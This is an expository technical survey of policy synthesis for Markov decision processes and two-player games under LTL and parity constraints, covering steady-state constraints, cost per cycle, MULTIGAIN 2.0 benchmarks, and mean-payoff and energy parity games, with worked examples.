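In one small example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and must complete ψ with probability at least 0.9. From the first state, it can complete ψ after enough attempts and then complete φ. In the second, it must commit permanently to one task. The best policy chooses φ there with probability 0.2, so it completes φ with probability 0.6 and ψ with probability 0.9. A deterministic policy must choose ψ there, so it completes φ with probability only 0.5.

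A policy without memory also does worse, because its choice in the first state can't depend on whether ψ has already been completed. Turning to φ with a small enough probability at each step makes this loss arbitrarily small, but the loss from determinism stays at 0.1.

Xuan and Wang also test the method on a 4-by-5 grid. The agent has to visit A and then B, and must also visit C with probability at least τ. In the corridor it slips to each side with probability 0.1, and hitting the barriers there ends both tasks. No policy visits C with a probability above 0.64. The requirement has no effect up to about τ = 0.21, but beyond that a higher τ lowers the probability of visiting A and then B. Solving the program took about 0.002 seconds for each value of τ.

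For every τ tested, the computed policy randomizes in a single cell before the first completion. One cell is enough because some optimal solution of a linear program has no more positive variables than constraints, and this program has one flow equation for each state plus one threshold constraint. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so at most one state can have two.

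The switch does not apply directly to GF c, because the agent never finishes that task. If it started maximizing reward after its thousandth visit to c, it would stay in w forever and fail. Xuan and Wang acknowledge that general LTL requires an analysis of accepting end components instead. But the switch works well for a co-safe task combined with an average reward. If the task were only to visit c once, the agent could go there, return to w and stay. This would achieve exactly P = 1 and G = 1 without unbounded memory.

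### Minimum shares of time

GF c doesn't require c to hold in any positive share of steps, so in the limit the agent can satisfy it in {w, c} at no cost. A steady-state constraint sets bounds on the long-run share of steps in which a proposition p holds:

ℓ ≤ Σ μ(x, a) ≤ u, with the sum over all states x where p holds.

In Křetínský's program, this takes two more inequalities and no new variables. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) lists applications such as aircraft maintenance, where component failure rates must stay below a threshold, and communication networks, where operators limit average delay and packet loss.

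Suppose the agent is in {w, c} and c must hold in at least a tenth of all steps. Then "return" must make up at least 0.1 of all steps, and by the flow equations "go" has the same share. "Stay" can therefore make up at most 0.8, so the best average reward falls from 1 to 0.8. The agent can achieve exactly 0.8 by staying eight times before each trip to c or, without memory, by leaving w with probability 1/9 at each step.

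In the full model, the same constraint may not have this effect, because μ is an average over runs. At θ = 0.95, the agent spends 0.45 of all steps in r, where c always holds. The runs in r alone satisfy the constraint, so an agent in {w, c} can again visit c ever more rarely, and the best average reward remains 5. At θ = 0.99, the share of r is 0.09, so the runs in {w, c} need to contribute only the missing 0.01, which lowers the best average reward from 1.8 to 1.78.

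Křetínský suggests a second version of the constraint that applies to each accepting component separately. For a required share of 1/f, the shares of the accepting states in a component must add up to at least 1/f of the component's total share. With f = 10, the value of {w, c} is 0.8 at every θ, and the front becomes

G = 0.8 + 82(1 − P), for P from 0.9 to 1.

At θ = 0.95 this gives 4.9, so guaranteeing regular visits lowers the average reward by 0.1. The designer should usually choose this version if every machine has to visit its checkpoint regularly, and the overall version if only the total number of visits matters, for example because all the machines share one sensor network.

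Even without a temporal task, an overall constraint can require the agent to toss a coin once and remember the result, as in the earlier example with two kinds of reward. Křetínský shows this with an agent that can move only once, from its first state to a second, and must give each state a share of one half. A memoryless policy either never moves or eventually moves with probability one, so it cannot meet this constraint. Memoryless policies are sufficient only if the policy makes all states recur together, although earlier work had claimed that they always are.

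Atia and colleagues keep policies memoryless by requiring the agent to eventually settle in terminal components of the MDP, which no action can leave. Křetínský considers this restriction severe. In the earlier variant of the example, c has an extra action that leads to r with probability 0.05 and otherwise to e, where the reward is 0. The component {w, c} is then no longer terminal, so an agent under this restriction has to leave it and earns 0.5 on average, although it could earn almost 1 by staying.

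### MULTIGAIN 2.0 and its running times

Křetínský's linear program is the core of MULTIGAIN 2.0, a tool by Bals and colleagues that extends the model checker PRISM. PRISM translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and builds the product. A Rabin condition lists alternatives, each with some states that must recur and others that must not. MULTIGAIN 2.0 then constructs the linear program, passes it to a solver and extracts a policy from the solution. Křetínský recommends limit-deterministic Büchi automata instead, because they are often smaller in practice and have a simpler acceptance condition.

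Three options deal with properties of the computed policies that users may not want:

- For finite memory, the user sets a maximum average number of steps between accepting states, and the tool computes how far it has to relax the other requirements. In {w, c}, with a required average reward of 1 and at most 200 steps between visits, the answer would be 0.01.
- For deterministic policies, it uses the integer-programming method described above and adds an average reward to it.
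- For a single recurrent region, it examines the components one by one. In the example model, only {w, c} is reachable with probability one, so this option would give 1 for every θ.

Bals and colleagues measured running times on square grids, with each cell randomly labelled a, b, c or d. The agent had to satisfy a formula with probability at least 0.5 and spend between 1% and 50% of its time in cells labelled d. In half the tests, it also had to maximize its share of time in cells labelled c. The table gives average times in seconds over 20 runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

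| Formula | 64 × 64, no reward | 64 × 64, with reward | 128 × 128, no reward | 128 × 128, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬b ∧ GF a | 1.3 | 10.1 | 26.1 | 128.2 |
| GF a ∨ FG b | 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 106.8 |
| (F a) U b | 0.9 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 158.4 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | 2.4 | 81.4 | 21.7 | 883.4 |

The larger grid has 4 times as many cells as the smaller one, and computation with a reward takes 11 to 20 times as long, so the time grows roughly with the square of the number of cells. Bals and colleagues attribute the long times for the last formula to the way they generated the grids. The automaton probably contributes too, since it needs eight states to track which of three labels the agent has already seen. The resulting product has up to 131,072 states on the larger grid.

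Adding steady-state constraints increases the running time relatively little. On the 64 × 64 grid, going from 10 constraints to 500 raised the average time from about 1 second to 2.3 for GF a ∨ FG b, and from about 6 seconds to 27 for F a ∧ F b ∧ F c. The running time also depends on the solver, but neither of the two tested was always faster. With a reward, the commercial solver Gurobi took half as long as the free lp_solve for F a ∧ F b ∧ F c on this grid, but more than twice as long for GF a ∨ FG b.

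MULTIGAIN 2.0 can draw approximate Pareto fronts for two or three average rewards, but it accepts the LTL requirement only as a fixed threshold θ. To trace satisfaction probability against average reward, the user has to run it again for each θ. At the run times in the table, 100 values of θ would take about 17 minutes for the first formula on the 64 × 64 grid and about a day for the last formula on the 128 × 128 grid.

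## How should cost be counted in a recurring task?

The average cost per step can favour the wrong behaviour when an agent has to do the same job repeatedly. Suppose a courier robot can take either of two routes on each delivery round.

| Route | Steps per round | Cost per round | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| long | 10 | 20 | 2 |

A robot that minimizes its cost per step takes the long route and pays twice as much for every delivery. The long route has the lower cost per step only because it spreads its cost over five times as many steps. In general,

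cost per round = cost per step × average number of steps per round,

so the two measures can disagree only if the rounds differ in length.

If every step costs 1, every policy has the same average cost per step, so this average does not favour policies that move the robot between the office and the coffee room quickly. Voloshin and colleagues warn that their method can return a policy that needs exponentially many steps for a single loop in this example, because any policy that keeps trying every action eventually completes the loop. They suggest writing a time limit into the formula or adding costs that favour quick returns to accepting states. Another remedy is to count the cost per loop instead of per step.

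### Average cost per cycle

Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, consider tasks of the form GF π ∧ ψ, where ψ is any LTL formula and π is a proposition that the designer chooses, such as "the robot is uploading its data". A cycle ends each time π holds. Let gᵢ be the cost of the i-th step and Cₙ the number of cycles completed in the first n steps, plus one. The average cost per cycle is

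lim sup E[(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/Cₙ] as n → ∞,

and the agent minimizes it among policies that satisfy the task with probability one. If π holds in every state, this is the ordinary average cost per step.

In the component {w, c} of the example model, suppose that "stay" costs 1, "go" and "return" cost 5 each, and a cycle ends at c. An agent that stays k times before each trip incurs an average cost of (k + 10)/(k + 2) per step and k + 10 per cycle. The cost per step keeps falling as the agent stays longer, but the cost per cycle is lowest when it never stays. The earlier optimal policies, which visit c more and more rarely, would have an infinite cost per cycle.

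Counting cost per cycle works only if the costs have a meaningful zero. Subtracting the same amount from the cost of every step never changes which policy is cheapest per step, but it can change which is cheapest per cycle. If every step in {w, c} cost 1 less, staying would cost nothing and every k would cost 8 per cycle. If every step cost 2 less, a cycle would cost 6 − k, and waiting as long as possible would again be cheapest. For the courier, subtracting 1.5 per step makes the short route cost 7 per round and the long one 5. Fuel and working time have a natural zero, but a cost made by reversing the sign of a reward may not.

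### From cycles to steps

Ding and colleagues reduce the new problem to the familiar one of average cost per step. Fix a deterministic memoryless policy that can reach a state with π from everywhere. Let T(x, y) be its probability of moving from x to y and g(x) the cost of its action in x. Two systems of linear equations describe what happens until the next cycle ends:

G̃(x) = g(x) + Σ T(x, y) · G̃(y),

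T̃(x, z) = T(x, z) + Σ T(x, y) · T̃(y, z),

where both sums run over the states y without π, and z is a state with π. G̃(x) is the expected cost until the next cycle ends, and T̃(x, z) is the probability that it ends in z. A Markov chain with transition probabilities T̃ and costs G̃ completes one cycle in every step. Its average cost per step is therefore the original policy's cost per cycle.

Comparing all policies this way would take too long, so Ding and colleagues derive a condition that an algorithm can check state by state. Let κ be the lowest cost per cycle, and let h(x) measure how expensive it is to start in x compared with other states. If the agent can reach every state from every other, a policy is optimal if its κ and h satisfy, for every state x,

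κ + h(x) = min over a of [g(x, a) + Σ T(x, a)(y) · h(y) + κ · Pr(the next state lacks π)],

where the sum runs over all states y. Without the last term, this is the standard optimality equation for average cost per step. Moving κ to the other side gives

h(x) = min over a of [g(x, a) − κ · Pr(the next state has π) + Σ T(x, a)(y) · h(y)].

We can therefore think of the agent as a contractor who pays all the costs and earns a fee of κ for each completed cycle. The optimal κ is the fee at which the best policy breaks even. For the courier, the short route leaves a net cost of 10 − κ per round and the long route 20 − κ. The smaller must be zero, so κ = 10. If the contractor earned the fee at every step instead, the net costs would be 10 − 2κ and 20 − 10κ. The long route would then break even at κ = 2, while the short one would still lose money.

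### Policy iteration and its limits

To include the rest of the task, Ding and colleagues build the product with a Rabin automaton and find its accepting maximal end components. In each component, at least one state from a certain set, called accepting states here, must recur. The algorithm starts with a memoryless policy that meets this requirement and keeps completing cycles. It then repeats three steps:

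1. Compute the policy's cost per cycle and the values h from a system of linear equations.
2. In each state, find the actions that lead to the lowest expected cost per cycle. If the policy already uses only such actions, narrow them down to those that minimize the right-hand side of the optimality equation.
3. Form a new policy from these actions under which an accepting state still recurs. If there is none, stop and return the current policy with the label "not optimal".

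The algorithm returns a policy as "optimal" once the optimality equation holds. One repetition takes time roughly cubic in the number of states.

The exit in step 3 is a limitation. Suppose the task is still GF c and the costs in {w, c} are the same, but a cycle ends in w instead of c. Staying in w then completes a cycle at a cost of 1, while a trip to c and back completes one at a cost of 10. The algorithm has to start with the policy that always goes to c. Staying has a lower cost, but c would then no longer recur, so the algorithm stops at a cost of 10 per cycle. An agent with memory could stay in w many times between trips and bring its average cost per cycle arbitrarily close to 1.

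Ding and colleagues state that the algorithm always finds an optimal policy if every memoryless policy in the component has a single recurrent set of states. The algorithm fails on this example, even though the example meets that condition. Their proof assumes that no state in such a component is transient, but c is transient under the policy that always stays. The proof does hold if every state is recurrent under every memoryless policy.

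Ding and colleagues also choose between components too narrowly, picking the cheapest of those that the agent can reach with probability one. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to a component that costs 10 per cycle or to one that costs 30, and another action leads with certainty to a component that costs 25. The first action has the lower expected cost, 20 per cycle, but the method excludes it because the agent can't be sure of reaching either component.

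### Alternating between low cost and the task

*Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* calls the earlier solution suboptimal in general and removes both restrictions. For each accepting component, its algorithm computes V, the lowest cost per cycle the agent can achieve if it ignores the accepting states. It then chooses where to settle as in the mean-payoff case, with V as the one-off cost of settling in a component. In the example above, the lowest expected cost is 20.

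Once inside a component, the agent follows the combined policy from the mean-payoff case, with cycles in place of steps. In round i, it takes kᵢ steps to reach an accepting state and then completes ℓᵢ cycles under the lowest-cost policy. Here ℓᵢ is at least i · kᵢ times the largest single-step cost and large enough for the average to settle. The cost per cycle in round i is then at most V + 2/i with probability at least 1 − 1/i. The agent again needs unbounded memory in general, but not if an accepting state already recurs under the lowest-cost policy.

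To compute V, the algorithm removes the states without π one at a time. When it removes a state v, it merges each action that can lead to v with each action available in v. Suppose an action costs 2 and leads to v, where each attempt to leave costs 3 and fails with probability 0.4. The merged action costs 2 + 3/(1 − 0.4) = 7. Every remaining state then completes a cycle, so a standard algorithm for cost per step can compute V. However, the number of merged actions can grow exponentially with the number of states.

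A linear program avoids this growth. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, maximize the long-run ratio of reward to cost while the agent visits a target set infinitely often. They point out that the per-cycle measure is a special case of such a ratio, and they solve the ratio problem in each component by converting it into a linear program. For cost per cycle, let m(x, a) be the expected number of times per cycle that the agent takes action a in x. The program is

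minimize Σ m(x, a) · g(x, a)

subject to m(x, a) ≥ 0, Σ m(x, a) = 1 with the sum over states x that have π, and, for every state y,

Σₐ m(y, a) = Σ m(x, a) · T(x, a)(y).

The program for average cost per cycle is the same as the one for mean payoff, except that it fixes the number of cycles, rather than the number of steps, at 1. It can therefore be solved in time polynomial in the size of the component.

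Chen and colleagues also avoid unbounded memory by accepting a small loss. In every state, their agent follows the minimum-cost policy with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it follows a policy that visits every state. They derive a bound on δ that keeps the loss below any chosen ε. In {w, c}, with cycles ending in w, the second policy could choose "stay" or "go" with equal probability. For δ = 0.02, the agent leaves w one time in 100, and its cost per cycle is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 10 = 1.09.

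### The case studies

Ding and colleagues test their algorithm on a robot that moves among ten locations, with three actions that cost 5, 10 and 1. The robot must pick up items forever and drop off each one before picking up the next. A cycle ends at each pickup. The automaton has 13 states, the product has 31 reachable states, and the only accepting component has 20. From every initial policy they tried, the algorithm found the optimal policy within two or three updates. In one case it lowered the cost per pickup from 330 to 62.4.

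The task in this test can't conflict with the cost. Inside the accepting component, the robot can't reach another pickup without a drop-off in between, so any policy that keeps completing cycles also satisfies the task.

*Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* uses a robot with the same action costs and a task where the conflict does arise. The robot must work at a job location and report at its base, both infinitely often, with at least one job between reports. A cycle ends with each job, so the robot can lower its average cost per job by doing many jobs between reports. The product has 50 states and one accepting component with 19 states. The lowest possible cost per job is 40.5, but Ding and colleagues' algorithm always ends with a policy that costs 50.5 per job.

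In five simulations of 100 rounds each, the new strategy reached an average of 40.56. The formula for ℓᵢ would require the robot to do at least 5,000 jobs in round 100. As a shortcut, the simulations let the robot move on to the next round after any job if its average cost in the current round was already at most V + 2/i. With this shortcut, the mean number of jobs per round was 130 and the median was only 14.

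Each report adds 10 to the cost, which is the difference between the two policies. The robot with the cost of 50.5 returns to its base to report after every job, but otherwise takes the same actions as the lowest-cost policy. One report per 130 jobs should therefore add 10/130, or about 0.08, to the cost of 40.5, which agrees well with the simulations. The number of jobs per round showed no upward trend, but its mean must eventually grow if the cost is to approach 40.5. The median can stay small because a few low-cost jobs in a row are enough to end a round early.

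The arithmetic also shows that the designer gains little from exact optimality. A robot that reports after every tenth job has a cost of 41.5 per job and needs only a counter. If every report matters, the designer could instead end the cycle at the base, so that the robot would save nothing by postponing its reports.

Chen and colleagues' robot collects items on a 9-by-9 grid and delivers them to one of two destinations, earning a reward of 2 at the first and 1 at the second. Items are easier to find far from the destinations, but longer trips cost more. The best policy circulates through six cells and earns a reward of 0.116 per unit of cost, or a cost of about 17 per delivery at the better destination. This policy already makes deliveries forever, so the method doesn't need to add random actions.

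### The cost of getting started

Because the beginning of a run does not count, neither cost per step nor cost per cycle includes what the agent spends before it settles into its long-run behaviour. Voloshin and colleagues include it by minimizing

J + λg

among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. J is the expected total cost before the run enters a recurrent set of states, and g is the expected average cost per step after that. Both are averages over successful runs only. The designer chooses the weight λ ≥ 0, which here has nothing to do with the price on failure, because the agent never gives up satisfaction probability for a lower cost.

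Suppose an agent can settle at a near site or a far one. Both trips take five steps, and the task succeeds with the same probability at either site.

| Site | J | g | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 5 | 3 | 35 | 65 | 305 |
| far | 45 | 1 | 55 | 65 | 145 |

The agent chooses the near site if λ < 20 and the far one if λ > 20. Since λ multiplies a cost per step, it can be read as a number of steps, and J + λg is roughly the total cost of getting started and then running for λ steps. A designer who expects the machine to run for 1,000 steps after it arrives can therefore set λ = 1,000. With λ = 0, only the cost of the trip would count, and the agent would choose the near site even if running there cost a million per step.

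Voloshin and colleagues prove that for every λ above some threshold, their method returns a policy with the lowest average cost, but note that the designer may be unable to verify that λ is large enough. In this example, the threshold is (45 − 5)/(3 − 1) = 20. If the running costs differed by only 0.001, it would be 40,000. Above the threshold, J can still be used to choose between policies with the same average cost, which would tie under a rule based on g alone.

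J can miss part of the start-up cost when the agent can go back. Suppose a two-way road connected the two sites. An agent could go to the near site first, travel on to the far one and return very rarely. Both sites would then recur, so the start-up phase would end on arrival at the near site, and J would be 5 however much the first trip between the sites cost. The average cost would be close to 1, so the total of about 5 + λ would beat both original plans for every λ > 0. This can happen under Voloshin and colleagues' method, because its policies take every action inside a component with a small positive probability. A designer who cares about the first trip between the sites has to add its cost separately.

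## What changes when an opponent acts?

In every model so far, fixed probabilities determine everything the agent does not control. A designer may not know these probabilities, or may expect someone to try to make the agent fail. If the agent must succeed whatever its surroundings do, it is in effect playing a game against an opponent.

Suppose an opponent controls state c in the example model. Each time the agent is in c, the opponent can return it to w or hold it there, with reward 0 in both cases. If a fair coin made this choice, the agent would wait one extra step per visit on average, and it could still get a mean payoff of 1 by visiting c more and more rarely. But the opponent can hold the agent in c forever, and then the agent satisfies GF c with a mean payoff of 0. The agent can avoid this only by staying in w, which fails the task. Starting in w, the agent can guarantee either GF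 c or a mean payoff of 1, but it can't guarantee GF c together with any mean payoff above 0.

The parity condition never lowers the best mean payoff in an accepting end component of an MDP, but it can in a game, so an algorithm has to handle the priorities and the rewards together.

### Mean-payoff parity games

An agent and an opponent play a mean-payoff parity game on a finite graph. The agent chooses the next state in some states, and the opponent chooses it in the others. Every state has a priority and every edge has an integer reward. There are no random moves, so one deterministic strategy for each player produces a single run. Let n be the number of states, m the number of edges, d the number of priorities and W the largest absolute value of a reward.

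Chatterjee, Henzinger and Svozil (2017), in *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, define the payoff of a run as its mean payoff if the smallest recurring priority is even, and as −∞ otherwise. The value of a state x is

sup over σ of inf over π of payoff(x, σ, π),

where σ is the agent's strategy and π the opponent's. The −∞ gives the task strict priority, since no reward can make up for a failed run. In the example above, the value of w is 0.

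The value problem is to compute this number for every state. The threshold problem is to find the states from which the agent can guarantee both the parity condition and a mean payoff of at least ν, whatever the opponent does. From every other state, the opponent has a strategy that prevents the agent from achieving both.

### The recursive algorithm

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński introduced these games in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2005), along with a recursive algorithm. The algorithm's main tool is the attractor of a set S, which contains the states from which a given player can force a visit to S. The algorithm computes the attractor by starting with S and repeatedly adding that player's states that have at least one edge into the set, and the opponent's states whose edges all lead into it.

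If the smallest priority is even, say 0, the algorithm removes states where the opponent wins. For the threshold problem, it repeats two steps until neither removes anything:

1. Solve the game for the mean payoff alone. Remove the states where the opponent can keep it below ν, together with the opponent's attractor to them.
2. Compute the agent's attractor to the states of priority 0. The states outside it form a smaller game with fewer priorities. Solve that game recursively and remove the states where the opponent wins, together with the opponent's attractor to them.

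The agent can't leave the smaller game in step 2, because any state where it could move into the attractor would already belong to the attractor. The opponent's winning strategy in the smaller game therefore also wins the full game.

When the only priorities are 0 and 1, the agent can do either of two things from every state that remains at the end: force a visit to priority 0 or guarantee a mean payoff of ν. As in an MDP, it achieves both together by pursuing the mean payoff for longer and longer periods and visiting priority 0 in between.

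In the game on w and c with ν = 0.5, the opponent can hold the mean payoff at 0 from c, so step 1 removes c. The agent can stay in w, so the opponent's attractor does not include it. Step 2 then removes w because no state of priority 0 remains, and the opponent wins everywhere. With ν = 0, neither step removes anything and the agent wins everywhere.

If the smallest priority is odd, say 1, the algorithm collects states where the agent wins:

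1. Compute the opponent's attractor to the states of priority 1. In the smaller game outside it, the opponent can't force a visit to priority 1. Solve that game recursively.
2. If the agent wins from some of its states, add them and the agent's attractor to them to the agent's winning region. Delete all these states from the graph and return to step 1.
3. If the agent wins from none of them, the opponent wins from all the states that are left.

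In step 3, the opponent plays its winning strategy while the run is in the smaller game and heads for priority 1 whenever the run leaves that game. If the run leaves infinitely often, it visits priority 1 infinitely often and the task fails. Otherwise, the run eventually stays in the smaller game, where the opponent wins.

In the earlier machine model, the task is to visit repair only finitely often. Suppose an opponent controls the fast mode and can send the machine to repair at any step. For ν = 3, the opponent's attractor to repair contains repair and "fast", which leaves {slow} as the smaller game. The agent wins there by earning 3 per step. The agent's attractor to "slow" contains repair but not "fast", because the opponent could keep the machine in the fast mode. Only "fast" is left for the second pass, and the agent wins there too. It earns 8 per step if the machine stays in "fast",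 and it switches to "slow" if the opponent sends the machine to repair. For ν = 4, the agent does not win in {slow}, so the algorithm stops with the opponent winning everywhere. The opponent therefore lowers the value from 8 to 3.

### How hard are these games?

Chatterjee and Doyen (2010) prove in *Energy Parity Games* that the threshold problem is in NP ∩ coNP. Whichever player wins, the win has a polynomial-size certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. If the opponent wins, the certificate is a memoryless strategy, which fixes one move in each of the opponent's states. Only the agent has choices in the resulting graph, and a search for suitable cycles shows that the agent cannot win. If the agent wins, its full strategy may be infinite, but the certificate needs to list only the memoryless strategies used to build that strategy.

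The problem is in both NP and coNP, so it is unlikely to be NP-complete, since that would imply NP = coNP. The corresponding problem for MDPs has a polynomial-time algorithm, but none is known for this problem or for two simpler ones, mean-payoff games without priorities and parity games without rewards.

The recursive algorithm makes up to n recursive calls at each level, because each call removes at least one state. Each level has one priority fewer than the level before, so the running time grows exponentially with d. Before 2017, the best bound for the threshold problem was on the order of n^(d+1) · m · W. Chatterjee and colleagues lowered it to n^(d−1) · m · W, which is smaller by a factor of n², or a million for a game with 1,000 states. For two priorities, the new bound is n · m · W, the same as the best bound they knew for mean-payoff games without a parity condition.

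They save this time in the mean-payoff computations. Their algorithm subtracts ν from every reward, then estimates for each state the starting credit the agent needs to keep the running sum from falling below zero. It starts each estimate at 0 and raises it whenever the available moves show that it is too low. If an estimate exceeds nW, no finite credit is enough and the opponent wins from that state.

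When the smallest priority is even, removing states takes away moves of the agent but none of the opponent's, so the required credits can only increase. The algorithm can therefore continue from its old estimates, and all the repeated computations together take no longer than the bound for a single one. When the smallest priority is odd, the smaller game can also gain states between passes, as it gained "fast" in the machine model, so the old estimates are no longer valid. The algorithm instead starts with a low limit on the credit and doubles it until it finds states where the agent wins. Small winning regions need only small credits, so the time is proportional to the number of states found.

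Every finite value is a fraction with a denominator of at most n, so Chatterjee and colleagues solve the value problem with a binary search over these fractions. The search multiplies the running time by about n · log(nW).

All these bounds are proportional to W, not to its number of digits, so raising the maximum reward from 1,000 to a million multiplies the bound by 1,000. *A Pseudo-Quasi-Polynomial Algorithm for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, 2018) keeps this dependence on W but replaces the exponential factor with a quasi-polynomial one. A quasi-polynomial function such as n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

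### The energy condition and memory

An energy parity game combines the parity condition with the energy condition, which requires the starting credit plus the running sum of rewards to stay at or above zero. The rewards could represent a battery charging and discharging. The agent wins from a state if some finite starting credit is enough to meet both conditions.

Chatterjee and Doyen show that whenever the agent can win, it can do so with n · d · W memory modes and a credit of (n − 1)W. The number of modes can be exponential in the number of digits of W. For example, a robot might gain one unit of energy per step at a charging station and have to visit a target n − 1 steps away repeatedly, where each step of the journey uses W units. Before each round trip, it has to charge for 2(n − 1)W steps. With n = 11 and W = 1,000, it has to count 20,000 charging steps.

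The agent's strategy combines two memoryless ones. Under a "good-for-energy" strategy, every cycle that the run completes either gains energy or breaks even and has an even smallest priority. An attractor strategy leads to the smallest priority in the game. If that priority is even, the agent

1. follows the good-for-energy strategy until its energy has risen by (n − 1)W;
2. plays the strategy for the smaller game of the recursion wherever it can't force a visit to the smallest priority;
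3. goes to the smallest priority as soon as it can force a visit, and then starts again.

The energy gained in the first phase covers the possible losses in the other two. If the energy never rises by that much, the cycles must have zero net energy change from some point on, so their smallest priorities are even and the task succeeds anyway.

To find a good-for-energy strategy, Chatterjee and Doyen do fold the parity condition into the reward. They add

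(−1)ᵏ / (n + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

to the reward of every step from a state with priority k. Over a cycle without repeated states, these additions sum to less than 1 in absolute value, so they can't change the sign of a total that was at least 1 or at most −1. If the total was 0, the smallest priority on the cycle outweighs the others, and the new total is positive exactly if that priority is even. This bonus doesn't replace the whole task. An agent that gains energy with every step in w still has no reason to leave for c, which is why the strategy also needs its visits to the smallest priority.

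The opponent needs no memory in either kind of game. In the proof for energy parity games, the opponent can go left or right at some state, and the agent has one strategy that wins if the opponent always goes left and another that wins if it always goes right. If the opponent alternates, the agent splits the run at each visit to this state. It treats the pieces that begin with a left turn as one run and those that begin with a right turn as another, and plays the matching strategy in each. In each of these two runs, the energy at later visits to the state is never below its level at the first visit, so alternating doesn't drain the agent's energy. The smallest recurring priority of the combined run is even because it is also the smallest recurring priority of one of these two runs, whether or not the opponent eventually stops alternating.

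The agent, by contrast, may need infinite memory in a mean-payoff parity game. The earlier calculation for {w, c} shows this, because an MDP without random moves is a game where the opponent controls no states.

### From averages to energy

Any strategy that wins an energy parity game also guarantees a mean payoff of at least 0. With a starting credit of k, the running sum never falls below −k, so the average after N steps is at least −k/N, which tends to 0 as N grows.

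The converse fails at the critical threshold. If we subtract ν = 1 from the rewards in the original {w, c}, the agent loses 2 units on each trip and never recovers them, so any finite credit eventually runs out even if the mean payoff is 0.

Chatterjee and Doyen solve this problem by adding 1/(n + 1) to every reward. The printed theorem omits this shift, but the proof uses it. With n = 2, "stay" now earns 1/3 and a trip loses 4/3, so the agent can stay four times before each trip and never run out of energy. Under the original rewards, this strategy has a mean payoff of 2/3.

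Winning the shifted energy game shows that the value, after subtracting ν, is at least −1/(n + 1). If all rewards are integers after this subtraction, the value is a fraction with a denominator of at most n. The largest negative such fraction is −1/n, which is less than −1/(n + 1), so the value must be at least 0. Conversely, an agent that can guarantee 0 with unlimited memory can guarantee −1/(n + 1) with finite memory. The shift raises this guarantee to 0, so the agent wins the energy game. The threshold problem for mean-payoff parity games therefore reduces to an energy parity game on the same graph. For a threshold ν = a/b, multiplying every reward by b and then subtracting a makes all the rewards integers.

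If the agent may use only finite memory, the two conditions are equivalent without any shift. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) proves this in a lemma. Fixing a finite-memory strategy leaves a finite graph in which only the opponent has choices. Every reachable cycle in this graph must have a total of at least 0, because the opponent could repeat a negative cycle forever and push the mean payoff below 0. Any finite path consists of such cycles and a remainder without repeated states, so the running sum can't fall below the remainder's total, and a finite credit covers any deficit.

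For example, with ν = 0.9 in the original {w, c}, the rewards become 1 for "stay" and −9 each for "go" and "return". An agent that starts in w with no credit can stay 18 times, use the 18 units on a trip to c and back, and repeat this forever.

Najib uses the lemma for an extension of alternating-time temporal logic. The original logic can express that a group of agents has a joint strategy to enforce a temporal property whatever the other agents do. The extension can also require the same strategy to guarantee a mean payoff. To check such a formula, the algorithm builds a game in which the group moves first and the others respond, and combines it with a parity automaton. The automaton reads one label per round instead of one per move, so that "next" still refers to the next round.

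With one average reward, this check is complete for doubly exponential time, whether or not memory is limited, so adding the reward doesn't raise the worst-case complexity of the logic. As with a single agent, limiting memory can matter only at the highest threshold the group can guarantee. For several average rewards and a temporal task, Najib gets the same complexity with finite memory but leaves open whether any algorithm can solve the problem with unlimited memory.

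### A fair coin breaks the equivalence

Consider an MDP with a single task-satisfying loop, where a fair coin determines whether each step earns +1 or −1. The agent has no choices. By the law of large numbers, its mean payoff is 0 with probability one. Yet for every starting credit k, the energy condition fails with probability one. The probability that the agent's energy reaches N before it falls below zero is

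(k + 1)/(N + 1),

which tends to 0 as N grows, and with probability one the energy doesn't stay between 0 and N forever. With a credit of 100, the agent has about a 69% chance of lasting 10,000 steps and about an 8% chance of lasting a million.

In a game, an opponent that can complete a negative cycle once can repeat it forever. If the moves are random instead, a negative cycle can still repeat often enough to exhaust any finite credit, but gains balance the losses in the long run. One such stretch of losses is enough to violate the energy condition, but it doesn't change the mean payoff, which depends only on the long-run balance.

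The shift that works for games, which here would add a small amount ε < 1 to what every toss earns, doesn't help. The agent's energy would tend to rise, and a large credit would make failure unlikely, but there would still be a positive probability of starting with a run of tails long enough to exhaust the credit. An agent can therefore satisfy the energy condition alone with probability one only if no possible finite history violates it, the same requirement it would face against an opponent.

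*Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, which introduced the winning end components used earlier, finds that the complexity differs too. Deciding whether an agent in an MDP can satisfy parity and energy with probability one is in NP ∩ coNP, while deciding the same for parity and a mean-payoff threshold takes only polynomial time.

### Ranking correct systems

Many different systems often satisfy the same specification. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) uses games to construct the best one automatically. For example, if a controller has to answer every request, a designer may prefer one that answers quickly and sends no unnecessary answers. The paper expresses such preferences as several rewards, ranked by importance. In a lexicographic mean-payoff game, the agent maximizes the average of the first reward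 and uses each later reward only to break ties. If the specification also requires something to happen eventually, the game has a parity condition as well.

For example, three controllers could grant a client access to a shared resource. The first grants access at every step, the second exactly when the client asks, and the third at every tenth step. All three answer every request. Against the worst possible client, their costs per step are as follows.

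| Controller | Waiting, if the client tries to maximize it | Unnecessary grants, if the client tries to maximize them |
|---|---|---|
| grants at every step | 0 | 1 |
| grants on request | 0 | 0 |
| grants at every tenth step | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The second controller is best under either order of importance. The first is better than the third if waiting matters most, and worse if unnecessary grants matter most.

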